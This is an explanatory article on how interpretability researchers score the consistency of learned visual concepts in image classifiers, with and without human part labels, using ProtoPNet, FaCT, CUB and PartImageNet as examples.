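# Judging visual concept explanations with and without human labels: how consistency scores work and how they compare

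## What is a visual concept, and what does it mean for one to be consistent?

Concept-based explanations describe an image classifier's decisions through visual patterns it has learned, such as a wheel, a beak or a patch of fur. They grew out of dissatisfaction with heat maps, an older kind of explanation. A heat map marks how much each pixel mattered to a decision, so it shows only which locations were important. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". The heat map does not explain the mistake, but the paper's concept-based method traced it to two patterns, dirt and ski pants, which are both common in photographs of people with shovels.

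Some evidence suggests that the difference matters to users. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, review an experiment in which fifty people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Almost everyone answered correctly with concept scores, but with heat maps 52 percent did, which is about what guessing would give.

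A concept is a pattern that a vision model has learned and whose strength can be measured in each image. The measurement starts from the model's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for an image. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the activations of all the inputs where the pattern occurs.

### From a number to a row of pictures

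The "wheel" concept in *FaCT* (2025), by Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, shows how a person can inspect such a pattern. FaCT is an image classifier whose decisions pass through a large dictionary of concepts. The network represents the image as a coarse grid of positions, and each concept has a strength at each position, usually zero. In the last block of one of the paper's networks, the dictionary holds 16,384 concepts, at most 16 of which are active at any position.

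Suppose the wheel concept has strengths of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 at three positions on a photograph of a bus, and zero everywhere else. Its activation for the whole image is the sum, 4.0. An attribution map divides this 4.0 among the photograph's pixels according to how much each one contributes. In FaCT, the contributions add up to exactly 4.0 because every layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the image. Many other methods only approximate the map, often by enlarging the coarse grid of concept strengths to the size of the photograph.

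Because one map of one bus does not reveal what the concept is, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues rank test images by activation and show the strongest, each with its map. If the maps fall on the wheels of buses, cars and bicycles alike, a viewer will call the concept "wheel". Viewers need the maps as well as the photographs. In the instructions for a user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues included a concept whose images at first suggest the colour black, but the maps rule that reading out, since a concept for black would have highlighted the whole black region.

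Concepts exist at different depths of the network, and the simple ones contribute to the complex ones. In FaCT, an early-layer concept for curves supplies 2.9 percent of the wheel concept's activation in one example, and an early-layer concept for yellow supplies 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus".

Saying that a concept contributed to a decision is useful only if the concept means the same thing each time. Suppose someone concludes from ten photographs that a concept means "wheel". If they then learn that it contributed to the decision on an eleventh, they will assume it picked out a wheel there too. Consistency would justify that assumption.

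### Where concepts come from

The methods that produce concepts differ in whether anybody chose the concepts in advance, and in which images a concept can respond to.

A part-prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced this design as ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species. The network turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and compares every cell with learned prototypes, ten per species, each tied to a patch of a training photograph. Each prototype's score is its best match anywhere in the grid. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The higher score counts as evidence for the right species. Chen and colleagues supplied only the species of each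 bird in training, without marking the heads.

Concept bottleneck models instead start with concepts that people have specified. The classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) first predicts a fixed list of concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For birds, the list has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape; for knee X-rays, it has 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct that one value, and the model updates its prediction of how severe the arthritis is. The bird labels are coarse because Koh and colleagues set each attribute for a whole species by majority vote, so a crow is labelled black-winged even in a photograph that hides its wings.

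Labels of this sort are expensive, and many newer bottleneck models do without them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. Some models take their concepts from a pretrained language model or vision-language model, and others discover patterns in the data and attach words afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) points out that discovered concepts come without an interpretation, so people have to work one out.

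It is also possible to extract concepts from a finished classifier. CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, collects the images that a classifier assigns to one class, rightly or wrongly, cuts them into crops and records the activations of each crop in a table *A*. It then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

*A* ≈ *U W*ᵀ

The columns of *W* are the concepts, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For the class "chain saw", this produced six concepts, of which only two appear to be parts of the saw (the engine and the blade). The other four appear to be a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

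Sparse autoencoders also rewrite activations as combinations of concepts, but with a far larger dictionary and a limit on how many entries can be active at once. An encoder turns the activations at one position into a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the few entries with nonzero strengths. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations accurately, which requires no concept labels. FaCT obtains its concepts this way, and *ConceptScope* (2025) applies the technique to a general-purpose vision encoder to find biases in image collections.

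ProtoPNet's prototypes and CRAFT's concepts each belong to a single class, while the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and the attributes of a bottleneck model are available to every class. For example, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that their classifier mistook for volleyball. Using FaCT's shared dictionary, they found that concepts for a ball and for jerseys raised the scores of both sports. When they explained the same photograph with CRAFT, each sport had its own concept for what looks like the floor, with no link between the two.

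How widely classes share a concept can be measured by the entropy of its activation over those classes. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one class and about 6.9 if it spreads evenly over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. FaCT has an "animal eyes" concept that many species share and a "fox head" concept confined to two classes, which limits the entropy of the latter to 0.7. Consistency is harder to achieve for "animal eyes", because the eyes must be recognisably the same kind of thing across species, while a fox head only needs to look like other fox heads.

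### Four meanings of "consistency"

Researchers use the words "consistency" and "stability" for several largely unrelated properties. One way to distinguish them is to ask what varies while everything else stays fixed.

A concept is consistent across images if it picks out the same kind of thing in all of them. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) use "consistency" in this sense in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, and the word has the same meaning in the discussion below. They observed that a prototype supposed to represent one part of a bird may pick out different parts in different photographs, since nothing in the design of part-prototype networks prevents it. Alshami and colleagues measure a closely related property, which they call "semantic coherence".

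Huang and colleagues use "stability" for a different test, which checks whether a prototype stays on the same part when a little noise is added to the photograph. Neither stability nor consistency implies the other. For example, a prototype that lands on the head in one photograph and the tail in the next is inconsistent, but it is still stable if it stays on each part when noise is added.

Training can also vary, because a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers and a second run on the same data may produce a different dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports an agreement of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries, between runs of a common type of autoencoder that differed only in random seed. The paper's remedy, which builds every dictionary entry as a mixture of representative data points, appeared to raise agreement a good deal. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski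 and Chung, 2026) shows that the comparison was unfair because the runs with the remedy all started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before training began. In an experiment on a language model with random starting points, the remedy left the dictionaries further apart than ordinary training did (a distance of about 0.35 against 0.17). Some authors also call agreement between runs consistency, but it doesn't measure how clear a concept is, since a muddled concept may return in every run and a flawless wheel concept may not.

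Finally, the judge can vary. Two people may rate the same row of photographs differently, and two vision models may give different scores to the same set of regions. Such disagreement is evidence against the measurement, and we can infer little about the concept from it. Huang and colleagues give it as one reason to avoid human ratings, which they consider subjective, costly and hard to reproduce.

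The meaning of "consistency" still varies between papers. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a study of medical images, uses it for agreement between repeated runs of an explanation method on the same image, and uses "stability" for the method's robustness to image artefacts. Readers therefore have to check what varied in each test before comparing consistency scores.

### What consistency leaves open

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and a consistent concept may not be faithful. Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses to classify images. An extraction method could return a highly consistent wheel concept that plays no role in recognising buses. A network can also rely heavily on a pattern that matches no single kind of thing. A consistency score computed from highlighted regions alone cannot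 show whether the model uses a concept.

A consistent concept also doesn't need a name. In the instructions to their user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show a simple pattern that is easy to see but hard to describe, and they ask participants to count such patterns as interpretable. Naming is a separate step and is prone to error. The researchers tried CLIP-Dissect, a tool that finds the English word whose activations in a vision-language model best match those of the concept. For the concepts in the volleyball case, it returned "balls" and "jerseys", which fit, but it labelled the concept they describe as limbs "flexible".

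Bottleneck models with human labels have the opposite problem, because the name comes first and the pattern the model learns may not match it. Alshami and colleagues found that the maps of such concepts can be "consistently wrong", covering the whole object in image after image when the name refers to a small part. A "beak" concept that always highlights the entire bird would be consistent even though it doesn't locate the beak.

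### Comparing regions without naming them

Scoring consistency without labels requires a way to measure whether two highlighted regions resemble each other. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because the same wheel looks different in shade or from the side. The usual solution is to pass both images through a separate vision model and compare its feature vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent an image or part of one.

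Cosine similarity compares two such vectors by the angle between them. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

For the vectors *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the products of matching coordinates add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as *a* but points the same way, so its similarity to *a* is 1. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to *a*, so its similarity to *a* is 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

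The angle between two vectors depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are the same distance apart but have a similarity above 0.99. Real features often share an offset like this, which makes unrelated regions look somewhat alike unless it is removed. Brzozowski and Chung clustered features from the vision model DINOv2 and found an average similarity of 0.298 between the cluster centres, which dropped to about zero after they subtracted the mean.

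Parchami-Araghi and colleagues and Alshami and colleagues both chose DINOv2 to compare regions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained it at Meta on 142 million images without labels or captions (*DINOv2*, 2023). They used two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The student is trained to match the teacher's output on a different crop of the same image, and at patches that are masked in the student's input but visible in the teacher's. The trained model produces one feature vector for the whole image and one for each patch.

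Neither task involves identifying object parts. Yet when Oquab and colleagues coloured patches by the main directions in which their features vary, the same parts received matching colours across related images, even when the pose, style or sometimes the object differed. This makes the features attractive here, because two wheels should have similar vectors even though nobody has labelled either as a wheel. Human choices still influenced the features, since Oquab and colleagues selected the training images for their similarity to curated collections, including ImageNet. The features may therefore not work as well on images very different from those collections.

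Comparing the scores themselves takes another tool. One method may rate concepts from −1 to 1 while people rate them from 1 to 5, so the raw numbers do not line up. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. It is 1 if two scores rank the concepts identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* concepts and no ties, where *d* is the difference between a concept's two ranks,

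ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If two scores rank five concepts identically except that the top two are swapped, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues follow a textbook convention in which values above 0.4 are moderate and values above 0.7 are strong. Because the correlation depends only on order, two scores can correlate perfectly even if one puts every concept near the top of its scale and the other puts them all near the bottom.

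## How is consistency scored with human part labels?

The most direct way to check that a concept picks out the same kind of thing is to have people mark the parts of each object beforehand. A program can then test whether the concept's region contains the same marked part across images. Most scores of this kind rely on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), the bird photographs Chen and colleagues used to train ProtoPNet. In each of its 11,788 photographs, annotators placed a point on up to 15 body parts, such as the back, breast and legs.

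### From an activation map to a verdict

Huang and colleagues designed the part-consistency score for part-prototype networks. The score starts from a prototype's activation map, which holds its similarity to each cell of the network's grid. Five steps lead from this map to a verdict on the prototype:

1. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph.
2. Find the highest point of the enlarged map and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it.
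3. List which of the 15 parts have their point inside the box, writing 1 for each part inside and 0 for each part outside.
4. Average these lists over all test images of the prototype's own species. The result gives, for each part, the share of images in which the box contained it.
5. Call the prototype consistent if the largest of the 15 shares is at least 0.8.

The network's score is the share of its prototypes that pass. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of images in which the box of prototype *j* contains part *i*, and the network has *M* prototypes, then

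part-consistency = (1/*M*) Σⱼ **1**[maxᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.8]

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

CUB has about 30 test images per species. Suppose one sparrow prototype's box contains the beak in 25 of 30 images, and no other part more often. Its largest share is 25/30 = 0.83, so the prototype passes. It would still pass with 24 images but fail with 23, a share of 0.77. If 500 of a network's 2,000 prototypes pass, the network scores 25 percent.

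For example, one prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo had a largest share of 0.97, and its maps repeatedly fell on the head. The maps of a second cuckoo prototype fell on the wing, belly or feet in different photographs, and no part had a share above a third.

The companion stability score uses the same lists of parts. Huang and colleagues add random noise to each test image, draw the box again and check whether the list has changed. Writing *o*ⱼ(*x*) for the list of prototype *j* on image *x*, and ξ for the noise,

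stability = (1/*M*) Σⱼ (share of test images *x* for which *o*ⱼ(*x*) = *o*ⱼ(*x* + ξ))

If a prototype's list stays the same in 18 of 30 images, the prototype contributes 0.6. Stability has no threshold, but it requires the two lists to match exactly. If a box slides a few pixels and takes in the throat as well as the beak, that counts as a change. Two empty lists also count as a match, so a prototype that always responds to the sky behind the bird would be perfectly stable even though its consistency would be zero.

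### The original results

Huang and colleagues scored five existing networks on CUB, each with five backbones (the pretrained networks that turn a photograph into a grid of features). They also scored an improved ProtoPNet of their own, with two additions. One stops a prototype from counting for or against any species but its own. Under the old design, a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow had to ignore the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow. The other addition trains the deep layers of the network to preserve the spatial layout of the shallow ones. The part-consistency scores, in percent, were:

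| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet152 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Improved ProtoPNet, both additions | 70.6 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 72.0 |

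More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed on every backbone. Until then, researchers had illustrated such networks with a few chosen pictures, and Huang and colleagues took the result as evidence that chosen pictures are unreliable.

On ResNet34, the improved network scored 70.6, against 15.1 for the original. Most of that gain came from changes Huang and colleagues made before introducing the two additions. They changed the similarity function, penalised prototypes of the same species for resembling one another and chose new training settings, which together raised the score to 52.9. Confining each prototype to its own species then raised it to 67.5, and preserving the spatial layout raised it to 70.6.

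They also found that consistency tends to rise with accuracy. For a given backbone, the more accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes. Within ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes were easier to classify, and the score rose over the course of training. We would expect this if the network classifies birds by comparing corresponding parts. The link is loose, however. A ProtoTree with a backbone pretrained on photographs of plants and animals was 82.2 percent accurate with a consistency of only 16.4, while the original ProtoPNet on DenseNet161 was 80.1 percent accurate with a consistency of 21.2.

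### Later use of the protocol

The networks in the table are several years old, but later papers still reprint their scores and use the same protocol. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, for example, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) split the final layer of an already trained classifier into a few prototypes per class. They reported consistency scores between 49.7 and 65.2 over the same five backbones, higher on all five than the revised ProtoPNet without its two additions, which was the version they compared against. The version with both additions scores higher than their method on every backbone. Tan and colleagues used three prototypes per species, while Huang and colleagues used ten. Three were enough to find the head, belly and wing, and larger numbers also found legs, breast, throat and tail. Because the score is a share of prototypes, a method could in principle raise it by keeping only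 the few easiest parts. Tan and colleagues report that their lead grew when they used more prototypes, which counts against that explanation in their case.

The protocol was still in use in August 2026. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) presented a classifier with five fixed prototypes per class that compete for every location in the image. They tested its accuracy on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but could score consistency and stability only on the birds because the other four datasets have no part labels. OPAL scored 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability, ranking second on both. LucidPPN had the highest consistency score, 71.2, but it was trained with part masks from a separate model built to discover parts.

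The methods in this ranking use different backbones. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' ResNet152 results, while OPAL's appear to come from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network. ProtoPNet scored twice as high with VGG19 as with ResNet34, so a gap of 15 or 20 points between two methods on different backbones may be due as much to the backbone as to the method.

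A comparison within OPAL avoids the problem. Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between prototypes and the rule that each prototype counts only at its strongest location. Accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 percent, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. The part-consistency score therefore shows a difference between the two classifiers that is barely visible in their accuracy.

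### Scores that use masks

A point marks where a part is but not how far it extends. Some datasets instead have masks, which mark every pixel of a part, so a score can take the size and shape of the concept's region into account.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores of this kind. CFM is a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts, built on the vision-language model CLIP. The masks come from PartImageNet, which marks parts of objects, and COCO-Stuff, which marks objects and materials such as grass. To turn a concept's map into a region, Wittenmayer and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the strongest pixels that together make up 90 percent of the total activation.

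Two of the scores measure how well this region matches a mask using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. If the concept's region has 100 pixels, the mask has 80 and they share 60, together they cover 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5.

The locality score shows whether some concept fits each labelled part in each image:

locality = mean over labels *l* [ mean over images containing *l* ( max over concepts *c* of IoU(*c*, *l*) ) ]

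The consistency score contains the same ingredients in a different order:

consistency = mean over labels *l* [ max over concepts *c* ( mean over images containing *c* or *l* of IoU(*c*, *l*) ) ]

The order matters because locality can use a different concept in every image, while consistency must use the same concept for all of them. Suppose the label is "wheel" and two photographs contain a wheel. Concept A overlaps the wheel in the first photograph with an IoU of 0.6 and is inactive in the second, and concept B does the reverse. The best IoU is 0.6 in both photographs, so locality for this label is 0.6. But each concept averages only 0.3 over the two, so consistency is 0.3. If both concepts are also active in a third photograph with no wheel, that photograph adds an IoU of 0 to each average, and consistency drops to 0.2. The part-consistency score of Huang and colleagues has no such penalty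 because it covers only images of the prototype's own species.

The impurity score measures how a concept's activation is spread over the labels within an image. If *p*ₗ is the share of the activation that falls on label *l*, with the background as one more label, the impurity in that image is the entropy

*H* = −Σₗ *p*ₗ ln *p*ₗ

Wittenmayer and colleagues average this over the images in which the concept is active, and then over concepts. A concept whose activation falls entirely on the wheel has an impurity of 0. If 90 percent falls on the wheel and 10 percent on the door, the impurity is 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69.

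A concept can have low impurity without being consistent across images. For example, one that covers exactly one wheel in the first photograph and exactly one headlight in the second has an impurity of 0 in both, so its average impurity is 0. A concept that falls entirely on the background also has an impurity of 0. Readers therefore need the consistency score alongside impurity.

The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) suits concept bottleneck models trained on human labels, where every concept has a name and therefore a known region. Alshami and colleagues use it to test whether the attribution map of such a concept falls on that region. They set negative contributions to zero and compute

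EPG = Σ *M* · *A*⁺ / Σ *A*⁺

where both sums run over all pixels, *A*⁺ is the positive attribution at a pixel, and *M* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. If the positive contributions to a "beak" concept add up to 10 and the pixels of the beak supply 7 of them, the EPG is 0.7.

EPG can reveal when a concept's maps are similar across photographs but not concentrated on the part the concept is named after. If a "beak" concept spreads its attribution evenly over the whole bird, and the beak makes up 2 percent of the bird, its EPG is 0.02, however similar the maps are. EPG values for parts of different sizes are not directly comparable, because the same even spread would score 0.3 for a wing that makes up 30 percent of the bird.

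EPG and IoU also treat partial coverage differently. A concept that responds to a few pixels at the tip of the beak has an EPG of 1, because all its attribution lies inside the mask, but its IoU is close to 0. EPG is fairer if the tip is enough to recognise a beak, while IoU is better suited to concepts that are supposed to outline the whole part.

### How much depends on the settings?

All these scores depend on design choices, some of which affect the result in predictable ways. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for these networks, the 72-pixel box covers about a tenth of the area. Enlarging the box around the same centre can raise the part-consistency score but never lower it, because the larger box contains every point that the smaller one did. If the box covered the whole photograph, a prototype would pass whenever some part was visible in 80 percent of the images.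 A score of 70 percent therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the box size. Using the same box for every network makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of size still matters, because a network whose peaks fall just beside the marked points gains more from a larger box than one whose peaks fall on them. A fixed box also covers more of a small, distant bird than of one that fills the frame.

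Boxes that contain several points cause a related problem. The beak, forehead, crown, eye and throat all lie close together on a bird's head. A prototype's peak might fall on the crown in ten images, the beak in ten and the throat in ten. If the box is large enough to contain the eye in 26 of these 30 images, the prototype passes with a share of 0.87 for the eye, even though its peak never fell there. This result is right if the prototype can be read as "head", but too generous if it is explained as "crown". Tail prototypes are less likely to pass this way because no other labelled points are near the tail, so head prototypes have an advantage unrelated to how well the network learned them.

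With a threshold of 0.8, two prototypes with nearly the same number of hits can be classified differently, as with the 25 and 23 hits above. With only 30 images, chance alone can produce a difference of two. If the images are drawn independently, a prototype that would hit its part in 75 percent of all possible photographs still has a 35 percent chance of reaching the required 24 hits, and one with a true rate of 85 percent has a 15 percent chance of getting fewer than 24. Over 2,000 prototypes, many of these errors offset one another, so a network's score is much more dependable than the result for any one prototype.

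Consistency can also be scored without a threshold. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) computes the share of images in which each part falls inside a prototype's box, then averages the shares over the parts. If the average runs over all 15 parts, a prototype whose box always contains the beak and no other part scores 1/15, or about 7 percent, while one whose box always contains the entire bird scores 100 percent. The paper reports low values for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a more recent prototype network, and concludes that the prototypes tend to capture several parts. If the formula works this way, however, covering several parts at once would raise the score, so the low values are weak support for that conclusion. Averaging each prototype's largest share would remove the threshold without this side effect.

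Their study also shows that the choice of images matters. The original PIP-Net paper reported high purity, a similar measure that considers only the ten training images closest to each prototype. Schlinge and colleagues used the test set and obtained a notably lower figure. Their coarser grid (7 by 7 cells instead of 28 by 28) and different formula may explain part of the difference. Still, the ten closest images are by definition the ones the prototype fits best, and they are also the ones a person inspecting it usually sees.

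Reducing a map to its highest point is easier to justify for some networks than for others. The peak is the right place to examine in ProtoPNet and most of its successors, because only the map's highest value enters the decision. Tan and colleagues point out that other highlighted areas may contribute nothing to the prediction. In FaCT, however, a concept's activation is the sum over all positions, so most of it may lie outside a box drawn around the peak.

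The peak can also be unsteady. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the colours and sharpness of images, the peak of ProtoPool's maps often moved, while the broader pattern stayed fairly stable. A map with two almost equal peaks, one on the head and one on the tail, would behave like this, since a tiny change could move the box from one to the other. The box records only one of these parts at a time, while a score based on the whole map would show that the prototype responds to both.

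Even a steady peak may be in the wrong place. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph works only if each cell still corresponds to the matching patch, which deep layers do not guarantee. Huang and colleagues measured how well the spatial layout of the deep layers agreed with that of the shallow ones. On ResNet34 the agreement was 12.4 percent without their layout-preserving addition and 70.8 percent with it. Some of the older networks' failures may therefore come from misplaced boxes, in which case the score underrates their prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues avoid relying on the grid by tracing the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. That method has faults too. When they added noise outside the region it highlighted, the prototypes' responses still changed, by an amount that varied between networks.

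Masks avoid the fixed box, but the coarse grid still limits the result. CFM's version of CLIP divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If a concept's region is exactly one patch and the marked eye inside it measures 8 by 8 pixels, the IoU is 64/256 = 0.25, even if the concept follows eyes without error. A low IoU for a small part may therefore reflect the patch size.

Taking the maximum over concepts changes the meaning of CFM's scores more than any other choice. Locality and consistency both use only the best-matching concept for each label. With 40 labels, at most 40 of the 8,192 concepts determine the consistency score. If those 40 were flawless and the rest were muddled, the consistency score would be excellent, but only about half a percent of concepts would count as consistent under Huang and colleagues' method. The maximum therefore shows whether a dictionary contains a good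 concept for each labelled part. Someone who meets an arbitrary concept in an explanation needs to know how likely that concept is to be consistent, and the part-consistency score is closer to measuring that.

Taking the best of many candidates might also favour large dictionaries, since every extra concept is another chance of a lucky match. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained versions of CFM with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 concepts, and their consistency scores on PartImageNet were 15.8, 15.3 and 15.7 percent. On COCO-Stuff the score rose slightly, from 12.5 to 13.6 percent. Lucky matches from extra concepts therefore add little within this range. The test doesn't cover comparisons between a dictionary of thousands and a model with a few dozen concepts, where the numbers of candidates differ far more.

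## What do part labels miss, and why is it hard to do without them?

A score based on part labels works only for concepts that respond to something people have labeled. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with the masks in PartImageNet and found that several responded consistently to things that have no mask, such as a ship's mast, a helmet or the grass around an object.

### Concepts without a matching label

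These gaps follow from the design of the dataset. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts 158 ImageNet classes into 11 groups and gives every class in a group the same short list of parts. All 46 quadruped classes have a head, body, foot and tail. Cars have a body, tires and side mirrors, while boats have only a body and a sail. The masks cover only objects, so there are no masks for grass.

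Other concepts are more specific than the labels. FaCT has one concept for a minivan's windows and another for its chassis, but the closest label for both is "body". The blaze on a dog's face falls under "head". Horns also fall under "head" because He and colleagues chose not to label them separately.

The effect of such a mismatch depends on the score. Suppose a concept highlights exactly the windows, which make up 20 percent of the body mask. Its IoU with "body" is only 0.2, which looks like a poor match, but its EPG of 1 and impurity of 0 are both perfect. Coarse labels can also make a concept look more consistent than it is. A concept that highlights the windows in one photograph and the chassis in the next stays within "body" both times, so it would pass a test of whether it keeps to the same labelled part.

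Concepts that several classes share cause a different problem, because PartImageNet defines parts separately for each group. FaCT's wheel concept responds to both cars and bicycles, but "car tire" and "bicycle tire" are separate labels. Suppose the concept is active in 50 photographs of cars and 50 of bicycles, and overlaps the tires with an IoU of 0.8 in all of them. If the labels stay separate and the concept is compared with "car tire", the consistency score that Wittenmayer and colleagues use for CFM averages 0.8 over the cars and 0 over the bicycles. The concept scores 0.4 overall, even though it matches the tires equally well in every photograph. The part-consistency score of Huang and colleagues does not apply, because a shared concept does not belong to a single class.

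Some concepts are not parts of anything. FaCT's concepts include bright yellow, a wooden texture, shorelines and bathroom tiles. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained the model on the CUB birds, an early layer also produced many background concepts, such as branches and water. Concepts that people choose can also fail to correspond to parts. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, matched CUB's 112 attributes to body parts to check where a model located them, but had to leave out 23 that describe things like a bird's overall size, shape or colour.

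Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their label-free C²-score "superior" to human annotations. Their evidence on coverage is a handful of selected images, which they show next to the PartImageNet masks and a coloured map of DINOv2 features. The images show that the labels have gaps, but not how common those gaps are. In a dictionary of 16,384 concepts, a few could easily lack a label even if nearly all the others had one. Some of the gaps are also specific to PartImageNet. For example, COCO-Stuff has masks for grass, which PartImageNet lacks.

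Alshami and colleagues measured how well part labels identify a photograph's class, which is a slightly different question from how much the labels cover. PartImageNet's part lists add up to 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true values of all 40 concepts for each photograph identified the class only about 12 percent of the time, while an ordinary network that worked from the pixels reached 77 percent.

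The figure is low because many classes share the same part labels. If every part were always visible, all quadrupeds would have the same four parts, and the 40 concepts would distinguish only the 11 groups. A classifier could then do no better than pick one class per group. If the classes were equally common, it would be right for 11 of the 158, or 7 percent. Differences in which parts are visible and in how common the classes are could account for the rest of the figure. The result shows that networks use a great deal of information that the labels leave out, but not what share of a network's concepts lack a label.

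### Would more labels close the gaps?

The most ambitious attempt to label parts so far is *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which provides part masks for 100 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper also compares its dataset with earlier ones, including Pascal-Part, ADE20K and PACO. The last column below is the paper's count of part categories in each dataset divided by its count of object classes.

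| Dataset | Object classes | Part categories | Parts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 193 | 9.7 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 6.1 |
| ADE20K | 80 | 566 | 7.1 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 3.9 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 3.3 |

The figure of 609 part categories for PartImageNet appears to come from counting each class separately, so the heads of two dog breeds are two categories. The figure of 40 comes from counting a head once per group of classes. By either count, the datasets that cover the most classes have the least detail about each one.

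Li and colleagues took their lists of parts from the knowledge base Wikidata or, where it had none, asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. This fixed some earlier faults, and rams now have a label for horns. But the researchers aimed for three to eight parts per class. Where two parts largely overlapped, they kept the larger one, so an acoustic guitar has a label for its fingerboard but not for its strings. A flatworm has only one labeled part, the whole flatworm. The masks still end at the edge of the object, so grass has no label.

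The work took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours, or roughly five minutes for each newly annotated photograph. At that rate, annotating ImageNet's full training set of 1.3 million images would take more than 110,000 hours. All the annotated photographs come from that training set, so scoring an ImageNet classifier with them means using images it was probably trained on.

Existing segmentation programs could not replace human part labels. Li and colleagues tried VLPart and SAM. VLPart gave sensible names only to the kinds of parts in its training data. SAM outlines regions without naming them, and it worked poorly where parts had no clear edges.

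Even a much longer list would have to be written before anyone examined the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes this as a general limit of methods that rely on labelled data, which can find only "concepts that we were already looking for".

### Labels for a species instead of a photograph

CUB marks part points on each photograph and records whether each part is visible. Concept bottleneck models usually train on attributes that Koh and colleagues assigned to whole species by majority vote. The part-consistency score uses the part points, so it avoids the faults of the species labels. Those faults matter when testing whether a bottleneck model has learned its named concepts.

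Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original judgements for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82 percent of photograph-attribute pairs. When the comparison included only judgements the annotators were certain about, agreement rose to just 84 percent.

In about 35 percent of the conflicts, the species label marked an attribute as present although the annotator had not seen it, often because the part was hidden. In the other 65 percent, the annotator had seen an attribute that the species label marked as absent. This can happen when the sexes look different and most photographs show the other sex. Some conflicts are annotator errors, since only one crowd worker judged each photograph. A few workers recorded body and tail attributes for photographs that show only a head.

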